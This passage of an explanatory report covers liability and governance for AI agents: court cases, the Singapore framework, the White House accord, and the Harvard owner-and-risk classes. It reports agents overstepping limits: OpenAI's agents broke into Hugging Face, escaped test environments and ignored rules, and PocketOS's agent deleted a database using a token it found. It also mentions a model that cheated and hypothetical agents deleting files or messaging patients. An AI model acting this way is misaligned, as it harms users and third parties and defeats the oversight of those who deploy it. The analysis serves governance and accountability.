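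Decisional weight is hard to measure when software only recommends. Chang thinks the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. Under this test, a vendor's legal position depends partly on how closely its customers' recruiters follow its recommendations, which the vendor may not know. But the test stops a company from avoiding liability just by having a recruiter click "confirm". It also leaves out developers who publish a model for anyone to download, because they have no agreement with the employer who uses it.

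California has a similar rule in its regulations on employment discrimination. Since October 2025, they have defined "agent" to include any person who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, even if an automated system makes the decisions, so the agent is again the person rather than the system.

Workday denies that it makes the decisions. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to bring the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she let claims under California law proceed in June 2026, and in July refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended.

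On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a wider class action that it says would include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the court would have to examine each job separately because different recruiters made the decisions. It also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

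The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so their reports would probably look alike whether or not the software was biased. The argument about separate recruiters is more serious, because under Chang's own test Workday could be an agent for one employer and not for another. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

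### Contracts made by software

American contract law had rules for "electronic agents" long before LLMs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, uses the term for a program that can start or respond to a transaction without human review. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knows its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

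Despite the name, these rules treat the program as a tool. The official commentary on the Uniform Act says so directly, and adds that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Its drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

The Uniform Act's rule on mistakes protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program, but not people whose own program makes one. Someone who orders 100 shirts instead of 10 from an automated shop can often cancel if the shop's program gave them no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly. A buyer whose AI agent makes the same mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

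### Can a defendant blame the AI?

California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The last defence lets a company make Matthias's point that the AI's behaviour was unpredictable.

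The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes that argument less useful. The EU adopted it in October 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI systems used over the internet, is a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

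A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so technical that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving it. Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that couldn't have been discovered with the science of the time, although member states can restrict it.

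However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for property or data used only for work, or for purely financial losses. It would not cover Moffatt's fare or Mobley's rejections. National law still governs claims based on carelessness, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for special AI rules on them in 2025.

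American law is less settled, since courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, arguing that its product was defective.

### The regulator's tool and the prosecutor's problem

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, regards AI agents as tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised describing agents in human terms as a way to shield companies from liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the speech the clearest statement on the subject from anyone in the administration. Ferguson thinks regulators should apply existing law before asking for new powers. The FTC has since opened an investigation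 into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, which reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

In 2024 Ferguson opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled its order. This is consistent with his position in 2026, since in both cases he would hold the user of the tool responsible, and a developer that runs its own agents is their user.

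But Ferguson's remark describes a tool that does what someone told it to do. In the hardest cases, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents did something that nobody had requested. The FTC can still act because the law against unfair business practices doesn't require intent. It requires a substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC could therefore object to how a company tested or supervised its agents, whatever the company had told them to do.

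In the week after Ferguson's speech, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the statutes against hacking are badly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. To use it against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended its agents to get into another company's computers. Carelessness isn't enough, and recklessness about the damage counts only if the access was intentional.

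The Act works better when a company designs its agent to use sites whose owners don't want it there. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court held that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. Perplexity clearly meant its agent to use Amazon's site, so the dispute was about authorisation, not intent. By June the case was before a federal appeals court.

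An interpretationist might say that the agents themselves intended to break into Hugging Face, since that explains their behaviour well. This wouldn't help a prosecutor under current law. A company can be guilty because of what its employees intend while doing their jobs, but a program is neither an employee nor a person. The agents therefore can't be charged, and although the company could be, it may not have intended the break-in.

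Here the tool label protects the company, because a tool has no intentions that the law could attribute to its owner. Schneier's rule might remove that protection by attributing an AI agent's intentions to its deployer, as the law can attribute an employee's intentions to an employer. Judges and juries would then have to decide whether the agent intended what it did, a question on which philosophers disagree, and whether breaking in to another company was part of its job. Congress could more simply make it an offence to run a dangerous agent recklessly. For now, the victim of a break-in that nobody asked the agent to carry out can still sue for negligence.

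### One bad booking, three kinds of claim

Suppose Lena, who lives in Graz, uses a travel company's AI agent to book a trip to Vienna. The company launched the agent, which runs on another firm's model, in January 2027. The agent reserves a non-refundable 340-euro room for the wrong week. Lena's online storage is full, so the agent also deletes a folder of family photographs to make space for the tickets. An expert recovers the photographs for 2,000 euros. The three kinds of claim work roughly as follows, though the details would vary by country.

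To win a negligence claim, Lena has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The travel company let the agent delete files without asking, although booking a hotel doesn't require deleting photographs, so it probably has to pay the 2,000 euros. It also has to pay for the room if a careful company would have checked the dates. The developer has to contribute only if it was careless too, for example if it knew that the model tended to delete files and didn't disclose this. If Lena approved the booking on a screen that displayed the wrong date, the court may reduce her compensation. If everyone was careful, she bears the whole loss of 2,340 euros.

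Under the new European product liability rules, she doesn't need to prove carelessness. If the agent was defective, the travel company, as its manufacturer, has to pay the 2,000 euros. If the defect was in the model, she can claim the full amount from either company. She gets nothing for the room, because that loss is purely financial. She would also get nothing for the photographs if they were her work as a professional photographer. PocketOS couldn't have used such a rule either, because the database it lost contained business records.

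If the travel company books on Lena's behalf, she is the principal and the company is her agent under agency law. The hotel can normally hold her to the reservation because the company appeared to have her authority to make it. She therefore pays the 340 euros first, and can then claim them back from the company if it departed from her instructions.

Liability for the deleted photographs is harder to establish. If a clerk at the travel company had deleted them while making the booking, the company would have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised the clerk carefully. Since the AI agent isn't an employee, Lena has to rely on negligence or product liability instead. Under Schneier's proposal, the company would be liable for the agent's actions as it is for a clerk's.

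If Lena had downloaded the software and run it on her own computer, no travel company would have been acting for her. The hotel could still hold her to the booking, and she could recover the 340 euros only by proving that the developer had been careless and owed her a duty to prevent that kind of loss.

The travel company and the developer may have agreed which of them covers such losses. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, points out that such agreements don't bind consumers. Lena can therefore sue whichever company the law makes liable and leave them to divide the cost. But 2,340 euros won't pay for much expert evidence about why a model deleted a folder, so in practice she may recover her losses most easily if, as in Moffatt's case, nobody has to explain how the software works.

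## How should organisations and governments oversee AI agents?

Lena may eventually get her money back, but she would have preferred an agent that couldn't delete her photographs. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, while companies and governments can act earlier by deciding what an agent may do, who watches it and who is responsible for it. They can do this without settling whether the software is an agent in the philosophical sense.

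### Governing more than the model

The socio-technical approach is to govern the whole arrangement of people, software, permissions and rules, because together they produce the outcome. Suppose two offices use the same model to answer customers. In one, the model can read the customer database and draft a reply, which a clerk then sends. In the other, it can also change the database, and it runs at night when nobody is there. A safety test of the model would give the same result for both offices, but only the second office risks having the model delete its records overnight.

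Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply this view to an agent that deletes a company's live systems. The deletion depended on people who defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment, even though it looks like the machine's decision. Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" hides these people's role. Engineers call a system autonomous if it carries on without a prompt at each step, whereas Kant reserved the word for rational beings who can give themselves moral laws. A company that blames a failure on its agent's "autonomous behaviour" may be right in the engineers' sense, but it would have an excuse only if the agent were autonomous in Kant's sense.

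Medsker and Virmani go too far in tracing every such decision to objectives and limits that people chose. Nobody at OpenAI chose to teach its model to cheat, but the company did decide which systems its agents could reach. A company can usually change its agents' access much faster than it can retrain a model.

Most of the experts on the September 2026 panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG also warned against treating agents as autonomous decision makers, but about eight of the 29 disagreed. There is a good case for dissent, because a company that thinks of its agent as a tool that does what it is told may not prepare for it to do something else. Distinguishing the two meanings of "autonomous" resolves much of the conflict. A company can assume its agent is autonomous in the engineers' sense when it sets the agent's limits, and still refuse to accept autonomy as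 an excuse afterwards.

A harder problem for the socio-technical approach is that a large enough arrangement includes everybody. Medsker and Virmani themselves describe the resulting failures as "everyone's and no one's". Whoever oversees an agent therefore also has to divide the work and name who is responsible for each part.

### Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore launched official guidance on AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's (MDDI) statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying AI agents responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

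The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and reflects comments from more than 60 companies. (IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority.) It asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can reach
- make people accountable for it, with points at which a human has to approve the next step
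- test it before release and monitor it afterwards
- give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", what it can do with its software tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal. An agent that plans its own work but can only read files may be less dangerous than one that follows a fixed procedure and can delete them. IMDA also asks whether anyone can undo a mistake. An agent can move a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

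In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written into the model's instructions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite written rules against destructive commands.

IMDA acknowledges that people can't check everything agents do at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right. Among other remedies, it suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves 300 requests in a row, at four seconds each, is probably not reading them. But reviewers could also rarely overrule an agent because it is very good, so it would help for companies to insert a few deliberate mistakes and check whether reviewers catch them.

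Another case study shows how a company can apply different rules to one agent depending on the task. Dayos, which sells business automation, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be reversed and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

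Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. If the agent gives a new password to an impostor, an engineer can cancel it, but nobody can retrieve what the impostor copied before the next audit.

### The White House accord

Singapore wrote its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whereas the main American agreement concerns companies that develop the technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

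The accord had four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table combines them with the accord's terms, as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

| Each company's commitment | Date |
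|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways" | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
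| An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive reports | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 |

The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have committed more firmly to hiring an auditor than to having their boards discuss compliance.

The audit is also limited to whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intends only to search its agents' messages for a list of forbidden words, an auditor could truthfully report that the search works. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair because each company chooses its own auditor, though Desai's firm sells such assessments, which gives her a commercial interest in the answer.

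Under the accord, an internal team with real power might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June but the tests continued. A board committee would probably have been too slow, since only eight days passed between OpenAI's discovery that something had taken over its software store and the day Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The accord doesn't cover companies such as Cursor, Railway or PocketOS. Legislation might reach further. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill that would create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers.

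### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Singapore's guidance and the accord both assume that some organisation is in charge of the agent. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have developed a framework that also covers agents with no obvious owner. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they took the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves.

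The Charter of the Forest of 1217 required dogs in parts of the royal forests to have three claws missing from a forefoot so that they couldn't chase the king's deer. Officials inspected the dogs every third year, and the owner of a dog with all its claws paid three shillings. The charter thus combined a limit on what the animal could do with an inspection and a fine for the owner, and officials could enforce it without judging the dog's intentions.

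The Harvard framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, which depends on their relationship to a responsible person or organisation. This gives four classes:

- Pomeranians are low-risk systems with a clear owner. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city has to correct such errors and compensate anyone they harm.
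- Pit bulls are high-risk systems with a clear owner, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. They need closer regulation, but there is still someone to sue.
- Foxes are low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates them, although someone who deliberately releases a malicious model could still be liable.
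- Wolves are high-risk systems that answer to nobody. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock gives the example of an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no identifiable owner.

Weinstock compares AI agents to wolves and would rather tame them than set out to exterminate them, as medieval England did with real wolves. The taming would follow the way people are supposed to have tamed wolves, by feeding those that behaved well at the edge of the village.

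### When a system changes class

Unlike a dog's breed, an AI system's class can change quickly. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent far more dangerous, so a harmless shopping assistant becomes a pit bull when its owner connects it to a bank account. PocketOS's agent changed class when it found the token, without anyone noticing. An open-source model changes from a fox to a pit bull when a hospital downloads and deploys it, because the model then has an owner and a dangerous job.

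Agents can also end up without an owner. Zittrain describes "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after everyone has stopped paying attention to them, and Weinstock compares these to stray dogs.

The framework can accommodate such changes if people classify each deployment rather than each model, and reclassify it whenever its permissions, task or owner changes. A label given to a model at its release would soon be wrong. IMDA likewise recommends a formal process for managing changes, because even small changes can have outsized effects.

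The Hugging Face incident fits the framework less well. Farrar presents it as a version of the wolf scenario, yet the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had chosen to run them and later said so. OpenAI lost control of its agents but still owned them. The idea of domestication doesn't separate how far someone can control a system from whether anyone can be held accountable for it. The owner of a pit bull that slips its lead is still responsible for the dog, and treating OpenAI's agents as wolves would wrongly excuse OpenAI.

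The comparison with wolves is also limited because wolves breed without human help, whereas a person or company started every AI agent, directly or through other agents. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents giving one another work, until nobody can connect the result to a person. That may happen, but the agents would then be ownerless because nobody kept track of them. If the law were lenient towards the people behind untraceable agents, careless owners would have a reason to lose track of theirs. The law could instead hold the last known deployer responsible until it can show that it switched the agent off or handed it over.

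### Collars and records

Hugging Face noticed the intruders in July before it knew whose they were. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI agents and records of their activity to deal with this kind of problem. An identifier might lead to a responsible owner, as a number plate does, or it might distinguish one agent from its copies. The first kind is enough for a victim who wants to know whom to sue. The second would help people decide whether to trust an agent they have dealt with before, but it is harder to provide because anyone with access to an agent's notes can copy them.

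Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse agents that lack the equivalent of a dog collar, and that a shop could let them browse but not buy. Nobody would have to catch these agents, because they would have fewer places to do business.

However, an identifier helps mainly with agents that enter systems through authorised access. OpenAI's agents broke in, and an agent that breaks in won't identify itself. An agent could also steal another's identifier, much as PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Records are more useful in these cases because investigators can study them afterwards, whether or not the agent cooperated. Without records, nobody would know how the agents at OpenAI organised their attack.

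Complete records also reveal a lot about agents' users. The log of an agent that books travel, answers email and orders medicine would record much of its user's private life. Storing the log with the user or the deployer and opening it only after an incident could limit this exposure, but a deployer with the only copy might be tempted to destroy it.

### Loyalty to whom?

The owner of an identified and recorded agent still has to get it to do the right thing. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem among people in principal–agent theory. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has to use some discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt (2026) finds all three problems in AI agents. The agent that booked the trip to Vienna saw hotels the traveller didn't. It had to decide what "near the conference hall" meant, and it might have favoured hotels that pay its developer a commission.

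People manage human agents by rewarding good work, checking what they do and punishing them if they cheat. Kolt doubts these methods will work as well on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human could match. The Hugging Face investigation supports the doubt about checking, since the investigators had to leave most of the reading to an AI model.

This comparison is useful because it gives regulators a list of known problems and shows which of the usual remedies are likely to fail. But principal–agent theory usually assumes that a disloyal agent has interests of its own. If the booking agent steers people to certain hotels because its developer earns a commission, the conflict is between the traveller and the developer, and a rule that makes developers disclose or give up such commissions would address it. Kolt's own conclusions also concern what people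 should build and regulate, since he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility, liability and inclusivity. Inclusivity here means, roughly, that agents should serve other people as well as their users.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* is more cautious. It argues that courts and lawmakers should update agency law step by step, because nobody can foresee all the complications well enough to design a legal framework for AI agents from scratch. Each new rule would then respond to a real dispute, but the process is slow, as Mobley's unfinished case against Workday shows.

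### Should agents have to obey the law themselves?

A loyal agent can be dangerous too, if its user wants something illegal. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warned of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them. A human employee might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, and they argue that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They worry especially about governments, because an official who wants to break the law has usually needed help from many people, some of whom might refuse.

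The proposal's main advantage is that it could prevent harm instead of compensating for it. But the law is often unclear. Before the Perplexity ruling, for example, it was reasonable to think that an agent needed only the customer's permission to shop on Amazon. Refusing every legally doubtful request would make an agent close to useless, but going ahead would sometimes mean breaking the law. Some laws are also unjust, and people have occasionally been right to disobey them.

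Duties on AI agents are also hard to enforce. An agent may recognise a rule without following it, as some of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A court can't usefully fine an agent that owns nothing. For now, a duty on AI agents would also need a duty on developers to train and test them for obedience and to answer for the failures.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

Some scholars would give AI agents something to lose by making them legal persons, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have this status without being thought to have feelings. Weinstock prefers the term "incorporation" because "personhood" makes people nervous. If an agent without an owner had money and could appear in court, the people it harmed could claim that money. Another argument, made by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in 2024, is that AI systems that can own things and rely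 on contracts would have a reason to cooperate with people instead of fighting them. This assumes that the systems have reasonably stable goals, which is still disputed.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility. For example, a company could set up its riskiest agent as a separate person with ten euros in the bank, and anyone the agent harmed could recover no more than that. Compulsory insurance would help, but a government can require the company to insure its agent without making the agent a person.

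Companies are also a less helpful precedent than they seem, because a court can question, fine or imprison a company's directors, while an ownerless agent has no one in that position.

*The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that the law could achieve the practical aims of personhood more modestly, by treating what an AI system does as intentional for a specific purpose without addressing its moral standing. Like Schneier's rule, this could help prosecutors after a break-in, but courts would still need a test for when software acts intentionally.

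Even agents without owners may not need legal personhood. American courts can already hear cases about property whose owner is unknown without holding the property responsible, as in the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. A court might similarly seize the contents of an abandoned agent's account to pay the victims.

### A triage agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that reads patients' symptoms and vital signs when they arrive in the emergency department and ranks them by urgency. A nurse confirms or changes each ranking. In the Harvard framework the agent is a pit bull. The European Union's AI Act also classes emergency triage as a high-risk use and gives separate duties to the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it, although Medsker and Virmani expect no meaningful enforcement of the Act before 2027 or 2028. A sensible division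 might look like this:

| Duty | Who has it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the agent ranks urgent patients too low, and disclose the results | Developer | It can retrain the model |
| Announce every update in advance | Developer | Nobody else knows that one is coming |
| Test each version on the hospital's own past cases | Deployer (the hospital) | Its patients may differ from the developer's test cases |
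| Limit the agent to ranking, so that it can't send anyone home | Deployer | It controls the permissions |
| Schedule enough nurses to check the rankings properly | Deployer | It controls the staffing |
| Keep a record of each ranking and each change | Deployer | It will have to investigate mistakes |
| Name someone on every shift who can switch the agent off | Deployer | Patients can't wait for a meeting |
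| Enter symptoms accurately, look at the patient and overrule doubtful rankings | User (the nurse) | Only the nurse sees the patient |

A 62-year-old woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack. The agent ranks her fourteenth, the nurse confirms the ranking, and she waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five factors, familiar from injury law, that should matter when an AI agent is involved: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. These factors help show which duty someone neglected.

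If the developer's tests had shown that the agent often underrated these symptoms in women, the developer could have foreseen the mistake, and it is at fault if it withheld the results. If it disclosed them and the hospital added no extra check for women with these symptoms, most of the fault lies with the hospital.

The nurse's share of the blame depends mostly on why she relied on the agent. If she had time to examine the patient but approved the ranking without doing so, she shares the blame. But if the hospital gave her only thirty seconds for each patient, it had in effect decided that she would rely on the agent, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. If she typed "toothache" because the form had no entry for jaw pain, whoever designed the form is more to blame than she is.

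Suppose instead that the agent texted the woman, telling her to go home. It wasn't authorised to do that, so it deviated from its task. The hospital is at fault if it left the agent connected to the messaging system, and the developer is at fault if it had assured the hospital that the agent couldn't send messages. Neither can excuse itself by saying that nobody told the agent to send the message.

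It is also possible that everyone did their part and the agent still misjudged her, as experienced nurses sometimes misjudge patients. The hospital should then treat the case like any other missed diagnosis. It should tell her what happened, and search the agent's records for other patients with jaw pain who waited too long.
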